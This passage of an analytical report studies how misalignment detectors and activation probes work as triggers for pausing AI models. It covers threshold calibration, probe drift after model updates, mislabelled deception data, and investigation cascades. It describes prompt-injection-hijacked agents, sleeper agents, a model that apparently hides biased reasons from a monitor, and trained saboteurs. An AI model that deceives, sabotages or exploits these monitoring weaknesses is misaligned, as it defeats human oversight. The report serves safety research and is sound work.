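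Gao also proves that activations add no information for someone who has the text, a copy of the model and unlimited computing power, because that person could compute the activations from the text. But in practice, activations can make it easy to extract information that a text monitor would need far more data or computation to recover.

#### A monitor that caught none of 38 cases

Gao tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with tools that returned data containing a hidden malicious instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as caught if at least one hijacked attempt scored above the threshold, and as a false trigger if at least one safe attempt did, so one case could count as both.

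A monitor that averaged activations over the agent's whole input had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 cases with a hijacked attempt at the 5% cap and only four at the 10% cap. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold had to be high enough that a case with up to ten safe attempts would rarely trigger the monitor. A monitor can rank most attempts correctly and still catch few hijacked cases if a few safe attempts get very high scores.

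The result depends heavily on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recalculated the 5% threshold with only one attempt per case, the TPR rose from 5% to 36% for the text monitor and from 3% to 14% for a monitor combining text and activations. These figures are rough because the comparison included only 14 hijacked cases. The main test had 38, short of the planned minimum of 40, and Gao formally classes the evidence as insufficient. A monitor that catches none of 38 cases might have a true TPR of up to about 9%, which would still be useless for most purposes.

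#### Choosing a detector by its AUROC

The detector with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at a low FPR. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank requests well only where the FPR was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% cap its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing the earlier results, and a similar attempt for the 5% cap lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%. A developer should therefore compare detectors at the FPR it intends to use, on cases it did not use to build them.

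### When the harmless scores move

For the agents with planted instructions, the thresholds Gao set for a 10% FPR gave actual rates of 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20% for the text and combined monitors. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false triggers from the activation monitor would have been less than 0.2%. Gao used the same model and code for both sets, but the test cases involved different user tasks, and that difference alone may have raised the FPR.

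An overall false-positive rate (FPR) can also obscure differences between types of task. At the 5% cap, the text monitor's FPR was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app. Both of its false triggers and all of its correct triggers came from those tasks.

Updating the model can shift the scores much further. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of benign prompts crossed it. They then replaced the model with a related release without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, the FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

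| Update | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Instruction-following Mistral 7B, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Down about 95% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The first update made the probe trigger on about one benign prompt in seven. After the second, it missed most harmful prompts. The developer would have seen fewer alarms and might have mistaken this for an improvement.

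The running example shows how this can happen while the AUROC stays the same. With a threshold of 2.33, the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 37%. If an update adds 1 to every score, the two groups stay equally far apart, so the AUROC does not change. But the FPR rises to 9% and the TPR to 75%. If the update subtracts 1 instead, the FPR falls to 0.04% and the TPR to 9%.

Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim tested whether the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores could account for the change in FPR. Their calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 tests, compared with 46 when it used only the new mean.

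Some updates raise the FPR much more than others. Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of updates that mostly turned base models into assistants. Four later rounds of training on models that already followed instructions changed the FPR by less than a quarter. The two groups of tests also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

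Extra safety training may raise a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) more than other fine-tuning does. When Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions, the FPR at the worst layer rose to 1.6 times its target. The same amount of training on a safety dataset raised it to 21 times the target. A developer that responds to a trigger by training the model to behave better could therefore make the detector's later readings unreliable.

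#### Resetting the threshold

For harmful prompts, a developer can restore the detector's FPR after a model update without labeling any new prompts. It runs the benign prompts it used for calibration through the updated model and picks a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this, the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

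The reset restores only the FPR. After the first update in the table, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

The developer also has to notice that the threshold needs resetting. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, a check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of those in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved. Counting how many stored benign prompts crossed the threshold before and after the update flagged 94% of them, but raised a false alarm for 11% of the other combinations.

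Resetting the threshold after a model update is riskier for a misalignment detector than for a detector that classifies prompts. A benign prompt is still benign whichever model reads it, but the developer can't infer from a harmless model's transcript that its successor is harmless. If the update made the model misaligned, resetting the threshold on the updated model's activations would hide the change, as would any calibration on the model being judged. But if the developer kept the old threshold, a harmless change in how the model represents text could trigger the commitment.

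It is probably safest to report how far the scores on stored transcripts have moved and to investigate any large shift before changing the threshold. To decide whether the shift was harmless, the developer would need evidence from outside the detector, such as behavioural tests.

### Why the true-positive rate is less certain

Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate fairly well because harmless cases are plentiful, at least for prompts and transcripts. To measure its true-positive rate, they need cases that they can confidently label as misaligned. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that no adequate collection exists for strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Whether a transcript is an example depends on what the model believes and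 is trying to do, which is often unclear from the text.

Behaviour that looks planned may sometimes be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum playing dead, which deceives predators without any idea of what they believe. A sleeper agent that insults the user whenever it sees a trigger may work the same way. In another of their examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or may only have learned to write harsher summaries for some people. Distinguishing these explanations takes further experiments, such as changing what the model believes about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

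Role-play can similarly make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether anyone has broken into a facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. MASK would label the response dishonest, although the model may have been writing what it assumed the reader would recognize as fiction.

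A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. They think the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case its answers were sincere.

One way around these problems is to label transcripts using the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, there is little doubt about the label. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest. A probe might then score well because it detects talk about deception, and if it caught a model deceiving silently, the researchers would record a false trigger.

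Bad labels can make a TPR very misleading. Suppose a test set contains 80 cases of role-play and 20 of strategic deception, all labelled "deceptive". A detector that catches 90% of the role-play and 30% of the strategic deception would have a measured TPR of 78%, yet it would miss 70% of the strategic deception, which is what matters. Bad labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. One that responds only to strategic deception would score poorly on a test set made up mostly of reflexive responses.

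#### Too few cases

Even when the labels are right, there are usually few positive cases. The probe for false claims caught 7 of 37 runs at its strictest threshold, which is consistent with a true TPR anywhere from about 8% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues found no deception in 472 judged runs of Claude Opus 5, so they could not have estimated a TPR for that model from its own behaviour. A developer in this position has to use positive cases from other models or train a model to misbehave.

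A shortage of positive examples is less serious for building a detector than for testing one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for honesty on one to ten positive examples. The probes generally worked better with many added negative examples than with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and larger models needed fewer positive examples. But a developer can't test a probe on the examples that trained it. If the probe catches all of three additional verified cases, its TPR may still be low, since a probe with a TPR of 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time.

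Tests on whole models are even smaller. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether a person working with an automated auditing agent could identify models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The audit identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. This is encouraging, but with only two benign models, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below 78%. The test also provides little evidence about detecting concealed sabotage, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The audit was a full investigation, so its results don't carry over to an activation detector.

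A true-positive rate (TPR) for one kind of misalignment may not apply to another. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that probes for deception can miss a model that behaves badly without any conflict between its aims and what it says. A developer that publishes a TPR should therefore say which cases it used, how many there were and how it labelled them.

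### What a feature needs before it can be a trigger

Before a commitment can refer to a feature named "deception", the developer has to turn the feature into a detector by choosing a threshold, measuring how often ordinary traffic crosses it, and checking that the feature is active when the model is deceptive.

How often a feature is active on ordinary traffic matters most, because that is roughly its false-positive rate if nearly all of the traffic is harmless. Researchers often count a feature as active whenever its value is above zero, and by that standard a feature can be active very often. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) ranked features in a 70-million-parameter model by how well they predicted whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Most of the top ten were active on between 26% and 74% of inputs, with the highest-ranked at 74%. Another strong predictor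 was active on only 5%, so a feature can predict well without being active often.

How often a feature activates is also hard to guess in advance. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) measured features over 10 million tokens and found that their activation rates differed by many orders of magnitude. The rates also depended on how the features were extracted. When features could take a range of values, none was active on more than 10% of tokens, but when they could only be on or off, one was active on more than half.

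These rates are usually per token, but a developer needs them for the unit its alarm uses, such as a transcript. If a feature were active on one token in 10,000 and its activations were independent, it would appear in about 10% of transcripts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Activations often cluster, which would make the real shares lower, so the developer should count the transcripts that contain the feature. If there are too many, the developer can trigger the alarm only when the activation exceeds a threshold well above zero, set on harmless transcripts as it would be for a probe.

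A low false-positive rate is not enough to make a detector useful, because a feature that never activates also never causes a false trigger. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many features did not activate on shortened versions of texts that had activated them. The researchers kept only features that had at least 15 activating samples in 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of the shortened texts. This excluded an average of 35% of features from a group of smaller autoencoders and 79% from one with about a million features. The 15-sample requirement is awkward for misalignment detection, because a feature that almost never activates on ordinary traffic would make the best trigger but is the hardest to test.

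*SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows what a proper test would look like. It scores each feature as a yes-or-no classifier, measuring how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the concept is present (the TPR). The researchers could calculate both because they used synthetic data and knew which concepts each example contained. To test for deception in a real model, a developer would need labelled cases, and would face the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe.

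Choosing a feature after looking at those cases adds the risk of picking one that matches them by chance. Suppose 1,000 features have nothing to do with misalignment, and each is active on 20% of transcripts. The chance that a given feature is active on all four known examples of misalignment is 0.16%, but among 1,000 features, one or two probably will be. The developer would see that such a feature caught all four cases and might find a plausible name for it. On new cases, it would catch 20% of misaligned transcripts and trigger on 20% of harmless ones.

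## Using several thresholds for responses of different cost

So far, the developer's only choices after reading the detector have been to pause the model or leave it alone. If the first response to a trigger is an investigation instead, a false trigger does much less harm, so the developer can set a lower threshold.

### Testing and treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors have a similar choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing or order a test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

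A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose probability of heart disease is above 50%. If a patient's probability would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, the doctor would treat the patient either way, so the test would only add cost and delay.

The thresholds can vary widely for one disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which clinicians made decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. According to thresholds calculated from their choices, a stable hospital patient should have a test if the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, because a missed diagnosis would do that patient more harm.

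For an AI developer, the posterior probability of misalignment after reading the detector corresponds to the doctor's estimate before the test. Investigating is like running the test, and pausing is like treating the patient.

### Three actions instead of two

Take the earlier costs, C_F = 1 and C_M = 50, and add an investigation that costs 0.05 and always reveals the truth. If a needless pause costs $100 million, the investigation costs $5 million, about six times as much as the four-week search priced earlier. At a posterior p, the expected costs are:

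- do nothing: 50p
- investigate: 0.05
- pause at once: 1 − p

The expected cost of investigating doesn't depend on p, because the developer learns the truth and then does the right thing. Investigating has a lower expected cost than doing nothing when 0.05 < 50p, or p > 0.1%, and a lower expected cost than pausing at once when 0.05 < 1 − p, or p < 95%. The developer should therefore investigate when p is between 0.1% and 95%, and pause without investigating only when p is above 95%.

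The single cutoff of 1.96% is inside this range. At that posterior, doing nothing and pausing each have an expected cost of 0.98, about 20 times the cost of finding out which is right.

With the running example's detector and a 1% prior, the two thresholds correspond to scores of −0.16 and 4.77. Only 0.3% of misaligned models score above 4.77, so the developer would almost never pause a model without investigating it first. Among 10,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned, the developer would investigate about 5,660 and miss one or two misaligned ones. With the single cutoff, it would pause about 890 harmless models and miss about 26 misaligned ones. Using two thresholds instead of one lowers the expected cost per model from 0.22 to 0.036.

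Most of this saving comes from the investigation, not the detector. Investigating every model without a detector would cost 0.05 per model. The detector reduces that to 0.036, mainly by clearing 44% of the harmless models. If investigations really had such a low cost and were this reliable, it would be sensible to investigate nearly every model before release. A detector is more valuable when investigations are slow, expensive or unreliable.

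### Harm during the investigation

A misaligned model may do damage while investigators are still working. Suppose 10% of C_M is lost in that time. Investigating a misaligned model then costs 0.05 + 5, so the expected cost of investigating is 0.05 + 5p. The table compares the actions at four posteriors:

| Posterior | Do nothing | Investigate, no harm meanwhile | Investigate, 10% of harm meanwhile | Pause at once |
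|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.00 |
| 1.96% | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| 18% | 9.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 97% | 48.5 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 0.03 |

Investigating now has a lower expected cost than doing nothing when 0.05 + 5p < 50p, which gives p > 0.05/45, or 0.11%. It has a lower expected cost than pausing when 0.05 + 5p < 1 − p, which gives p < 0.95/6, or 15.8%. The lower threshold barely changes because so few models at that level are misaligned. The upper one falls from 95% to 15.8% because delay has a high expected cost when a model is probably misaligned.

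In the running example, the developer would now pause for any score above 2.46. This would immediately stop 32% of misaligned models and 0.7% of harmless ones. The expected cost would be about 0.076, twice as much as before but still about a third of the cost with a single cutoff.

The developer could also restrict the model during the investigation. Suppose a temporary hold prevents all the harm in that period and adds 0.15 to the cost, whether or not the model is misaligned. Holding and investigating then costs 0.20. This has a lower expected cost than investigating while the model runs if p is above 3%, and a lower expected cost than a full pause if p is below 80%. There are now four actions, separated by thresholds at 0.11%, 3% and 80%. With any number of responses, the developer calculates the expected cost of each and picks the lowest. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical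 decision making* presents Pauker and Kassirer's method this way.

### Investigations that give the wrong answer

Real investigations sometimes fail to reveal the truth. Suppose an investigation misses 20% of misaligned models but never wrongly finds a harmless one misaligned. The developer leaves the missed models running and loses the full C_M on each, so the expected cost of investigating is 0.05 + 10p, and the upper threshold falls to 8.6%.

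A developer with a posterior of 18% should therefore pause at once. If it investigated first and found nothing, the odds of misalignment would fall by a factor of five and the posterior would fall to about 4%. That is still above the 1.96% threshold for pausing, so the investigation would not change the decision.

| Investigation | Investigate above | Pause at once above |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.10% | 95% |
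| Always right, but 10% of harm occurs meanwhile | 0.11% | 15.8% |
| Misses 20% of misaligned models | 0.13% | 8.6% |
| Misses 20%, and 10% of harm occurs meanwhile | 0.14% | 6.3% |
| Misses 63% | 0.27% | 2.9% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. The audit by Treutlein and colleagues caught three overt saboteurs out of three, which is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%. A developer that relied on this evidence alone could not rule out that it should pause immediately at almost any posterior above the single cutoff. False accusations mainly affect the lower threshold, which would double to 0.25% if the investigation that misses 20% also wrongly identified 5% of harmless models as misaligned.

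The miss rate could be higher still if the investigation tends to miss the same misaligned models as the detector. In the extreme case, investigators rerun the same probe on the same transcripts, get the same score and learn nothing. A second probe trained on the same examples would help only a little. The calculations above assume that the investigation's errors are unrelated to the detector's, so investigators should look for evidence of a different kind, such as training records, logs of real use or behavioural tests. This evidence won't help catch misaligned models that score below the lower threshold, because nobody investigates them.

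The calculations also treat the investigation's result as a yes or no. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this simplification leads doctors to test too little when a test gives a graded result. Suppose the investigation costs 0.05 and produces a score. The score follows the running example's two distributions, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. If investigators always treat a model as misaligned when it scores above 1, investigating is worthwhile for posteriors between 0.5% and 9%. If they instead lower that cutoff when the posterior is high and raise it when the posterior is low, the range widens to between 0.3% and 48%.

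### Google DeepMind's two-threshold cascade

In work on probes for Gemini published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar arrangement for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They set each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives". Hard negatives are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past breach worked.

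When false alarms on ordinary traffic are weighted ten times as heavily as misses, the weights apply to error rates, so they correspond to (1 − π)C_F and πC_M in the cost formula. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would imply that missing an attack is about 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt, even though false alarms have the larger weight.

The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the probe they eventually selected, the change lowered the miss rate on short attacks from 17% to 8.6% and raised the false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. They also tried a hard cap on false positives, but found the results too confusing because scores jumped abruptly at the cap.

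The cascade adds a second threshold. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. It sends anything in between to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answer is final. To place the thresholds, the researchers first send every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, starting wherever this adds the least error per call avoided.

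Used separately, the probe and the language models had these error rates on test data:

| | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, short hard negatives | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

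The weighted error also covers long prompts, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts that reach Flash at the setting with the lowest error, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

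Sending more prompts to Flash than this made the cascade less accurate, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. For example, Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many of the short hard negatives as the probe did. So a developer can't assume that investigating more prompts will always reduce mistakes.

The disguised attacks, which another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, show how the probe and Flash can miss the same attacks. If their misses were unrelated, about 9% of the attacks would get past both, but if the probe missed everything that Flash did, 21% would. The cascade could miss even more, because Flash never reads a prompt that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

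Several conditions that make the cascade practical don't hold for decisions about a whole model. Google could count errors on thousands of labelled prompts, but no developer has thousands of models that it knows to be misaligned or harmless. Flash can also check a prompt quickly, and a mistake affects one request, whereas investigating a model may take weeks, and a mistake could halt a release or leave a misaligned model running.

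The error rates don't carry over either, because they are per prompt. If errors were independent, a 0.7% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 100 ordinary prompts about half the time.

The danger the probes address also comes from users rather than the model. They check what users write, and Gemini has no reason to hide an attack from them. A misaligned model, however, produces both the activations the detector reads and much of the behaviour investigators examine, so it might mislead both the detector and the investigators.

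### Deadlines, defaults and who decides

A developer that promises to investigate can use the investigation to avoid pausing unless it specifies when the investigation ends and what happens then. OpenAI has specified both, though only for single activities. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring in August 2026, and Help Net Security describes how it works. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and flag possible problems for automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

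The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But its force depends on whether the pause is automatic, as Fortune reported, or staff are expected to start it, as Help Net Security reported. If it depends on staff, a busy team could let the deadline pass without pausing.

Thirty minutes is too short to investigate a whole model, but the cost calculation can suggest a deadline. Suppose a misaligned model does 2.5% of the harm in each week it keeps running, and the investigation costs 0.05 however long it takes. At a posterior of 5%, an investigation that reveals whether the model is misaligned is better than an immediate pause if it takes less than about 14 weeks. At 15.8% the limit is four weeks, and at 30% it is less than two. A commitment could therefore set shorter deadlines for higher scores, or require a temporary hold above a certain score.

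If the investigation reaches its deadline without an answer, the developer again has only two choices, and the single cutoff applies. If the inconclusive result is no evidence either way, the developer should pause any model whose posterior is above 1.96%, which in the running example means a score above 1.34. This would needlessly pause 9% of harmless models if every investigation failed, but only 1.8% if one in five did. If investigations of misaligned models are twice as likely to be inconclusive as those of harmless ones, an inconclusive result is evidence of misalignment, and the cutoff on the original posterior falls to about 1%.

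The default action after an inconclusive investigation matters more than how often investigations are inconclusive. Suppose one in five investigations is inconclusive, the rest reveal the truth, and no harm occurs in the meantime. If the developer's default is to pause when the posterior is above 1.96%, investigating first remains worthwhile up to a posterior of about 94%. If the default is to carry on, the inconclusive cases have the same effect as a 20% miss rate, and the developer should pause at once above 8.6%. The commitment should also specify what ends a pause. OpenAI made one of its pauses open-ended. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said work would stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

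People who want to ship the model may close an investigation early and call the trigger false. If the model is misaligned, this has the same effect as a miss. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives even without an obvious commercial motive. To make this harder, a commitment can require investigators to explain what caused the high score, and show that the score falls when they remove that cause, before they close the case. The developer could also slip deliberately misaligned models into the process to measure how often investigators clear them.

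The threshold used in practice depends on which costs the final decision-maker counts. With the earlier cost ratios of 1 for the developer and 49 for society, an executive who counted only the company's costs would pause above a posterior of 50%, while one who counted society's would pause above 2%. The decision should therefore belong to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date, and the commitment should specify which costs that person must use.

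Independence may not be enough, because people can be reluctant to act at low probabilities even when the calculation favours acting. De Rooij and colleagues report that clinicians said they would treat tuberculosis only above a probability of 20% to 50%, whereas calculations based on the harms put the threshold at 2% to 3%. This may be because they minded causing harm through unnecessary treatment more than allowing harm from the disease. In one study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. A committee told that a model has a 3% chance of being misaligned might hesitate similarly, so it helps to set the default before anyone knows which model it will affect.

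Finally, a commitment needs a rule for retests. Gao notes that a threshold certified on one calibration sample has no guarantee over a series of redeployments if each depends on earlier results. In the running example, a misaligned model has a 74% chance of scoring above 1.34. If the developer could read the detector three times and keep the lowest score, the model would have nearly a 60% chance of passing, assuming independent readings. Repeated readings of one model would be more alike than independent ones, but the developer could also retrain the model slightly between readings. The commitment should therefore limit the number of retests and require the developer to report every score.

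## Whether a commitment should name a false-positive rate or a posterior probability

A developer that publishes a rule for pausing a model has to put a number in it. With an FPR commitment, it promises to act on any score that only a small share of harmless models, say 1%, would reach. With a posterior commitment, it promises to act whenever the probability of misalignment reaches some level, say 20%. If everyone agreed on a fixed prior, the choice between them would hardly matter. In the running example, with a prior of 1%, a 20% posterior and a 0.46% FPR both correspond to a score of 2.60. The choice matters when people disagree about the prior, or when the developer would rather not pause.

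### The premises of each form

The argument for naming an FPR is:

1. The people who have to accept the commitment disagree about the prior, and no data will settle it soon.
2. The FPR doesn't depend on the prior, and a developer can measure it on harmless cases alone.
3. Outsiders can hold a developer only to a number that they can check.

The argument for naming a posterior is:

1. Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its costs and on the probability that the model is misaligned.
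2. The posterior is that probability, whereas the FPR describes only how harmless models score.
3. The threshold should therefore move when the prior does.

All six premises can be true at once. The choice between a false-positive rate and a posterior probability depends on whether a commitment is mainly a way to make good decisions or a way to bind a developer that others don't fully trust.

With α = 1%, the running example's threshold is 2.33 and the TPR is 37%, whatever the prior. But what a trigger means depends heavily on the prior:

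| Prior | Chance that a trigger is correct | Posterior for a model exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 27% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 81% | 61% |

If the commitment instead names a 20% posterior, which is the right cutoff when a missed detection costs four times as much as a false trigger, the threshold moves:

| Prior | Score threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.76 | 0.0085% | 3.9% |
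| 1% | 2.60 | 0.46% | 27% |
| 10% | 1.41 | 8.0% | 72% |

Two people with priors of 0.1% and 10% for misalignment could both promise to pause when the posterior reaches 20%, but their thresholds would differ more than 900-fold in how often they trigger on harmless models. According to Karnofsky, an advantage of if-then commitments is that people can sign up without agreeing on how near the danger is. A commitment to a false-positive rate keeps that advantage, but a commitment to a posterior loses it unless the parties first agree on a prior.

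An FPR commitment does badly when the prior changes for a good reason. Suppose a developer finds that its previous model was misaligned, and raises its prior for the next one from 1% to 10%. A score of 2 now gives a posterior of 45% instead of 7%. A commitment with α = 1% would still not trigger, because 2 is below the threshold of 2.33.

An FPR commitment also reflects prior beliefs. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, makes this point about conventional drug trials, which control the false-positive rate. To choose a trial's size, planners must assume how large the drug's effect is and how patients fare without it, usually from earlier studies or expert judgment. Those assumptions shape the trial, but nobody writes them down as a prior that a critic could dispute. A developer that picks an α of 1% instead of 10% probably also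 has a view on how common misalignment is.

A commitment also has to define "false positive". The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) points out that the term has two meanings. In conventional statistics, the false-positive rate is the share of ineffective drugs that pass, while in a Bayesian analysis it is the share of passing drugs that are ineffective. With α = 1% and a prior of 1%, the same detector has rates of 1% and 73% under these definitions, and a developer could truthfully publish either.

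Committing to a posterior chosen to give a fixed FPR, as the FDA allows for drug trials, doesn't help. With α = 1%, the posterior in a developer's commitment would be 1.4%, 12.5% or 61%, depending on its prior, but the threshold would be 2.33 in every case. Ji reports a similar complaint from the statistician Frank Harrell, who says that tying Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates causes confusion because decision-makers need the posterior.

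### The observed score and the average trigger

"A 20% chance of misalignment" could mean that this particular model has a 20% chance, given its score. It could also mean that 20% of all triggers are correct. Geneticists use the average when they calculate the chance that a reported link between a gene and a disease is false. *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine* gives a formula that averages over every result past the threshold, including those far past it. For a detector, the equivalent is

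share of triggers that are correct = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With a prior of 1%, the two readings lead to different thresholds:

| What the developer promises | Score threshold | FPR | TPR | Posterior at the threshold | Share of triggers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To act on any model with a 20% chance of misalignment | 2.60 | 0.46% | 27% | 20% | 37% |
| To set the threshold so that 20% of triggers are correct | 2.07 | 1.9% | 47% | 8% | 20% |

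The cost rule needs the posterior at the observed score, because the developer is deciding about one model and knows its score. The average posterior is more useful for planning, such as estimating how many investigations will find misalignment.

If a commitment doesn't say whether it means the posterior at a model's score or the average over all triggers, the developer can choose afterwards. If the threshold is 2.60 and a model scores 4, its posterior is 80%, but a developer that wanted to play this down could say that only 37% of triggers are correct. The average is easier to estimate, however, because it requires counting how many models of each kind cross the threshold, while the posterior at one score requires the heights of both distributions at that exact point, where there may be no data.

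### How a developer could avoid triggering

The simplest way to weaken an FPR commitment is to choose a tiny α. In the running example, a promise to keep false triggers below 0.01% puts the threshold at 3.72 and catches only 4.3% of misaligned models, although it sounds rigorous. With a 1% prior, that threshold makes sense only if missing a misaligned model is less than half as bad as pausing a harmless one. Certifying the promised rate would also take about 30,000 harmless cases, so in practice there might be no finite threshold that the developer could certify. But α is public as soon as the developer publishes it, so anyone can see it and object.

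A less visible way to weaken the detector is to choose which harmless models go into the calibration set. Suppose a developer fills 10% of the set with harmless but odd models, perhaps ones trained to play villains, whose scores have the same distribution as misaligned models' scores. The threshold for a 1% FPR rises from 2.33 to 3.31, and the TPR falls from 37% to about 10%. An auditor who reran the calibration set would get an FPR of exactly 1%. The developer could also defend the choice, since a good test should include difficult cases. The commitment therefore has to specify the mix of harmless cases or require that someone other than the developer choose it.

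If the commitment names a posterior probability, the developer can choose a low prior. Lowering the prior from 1% to 0.1% reduces the true-positive rate from 27% to 3.9% without changing the stated 20% threshold. Unlike a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a prior of 0.1% doesn't look like a loophole, because many people sincerely hold that prior.

Genetics shows how much the choice can matter. *CASC15 gene polymorphisms reduce neuroblastoma risk in Chinese children* examined 11 statistically significant links between gene variants and a childhood cancer. It accepted a link if the chance that it was false was below 20%, and calculated that chance under five priors:

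| Prior that a link is real | Links that pass, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 9 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 0 |

The paper's text says that all but two of the links held up, which is true for the two highest priors. Publishing the whole table at least lets readers see this. Fixing several priors in advance is not enough without specifying which one the decision will use. *A comprehensive assessment of single nucleotide polymorphisms associated with pancreatic cancer risk*, the protocol for a review of genetic studies, lists priors of 10%, 1% and 0.1% and the same 20% cutoff, but its rule for calling a link noteworthy doesn't specify which of the three to use.

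A developer could do more damage by revising the prior after an alarm. With a prior of 1%, a score of 3 gives a posterior of 36%, well above the 20% threshold. If the developer then decides that 0.45% was the better estimate, which nobody could prove wrong, the posterior falls to just under 20% and the commitment no longer applies.

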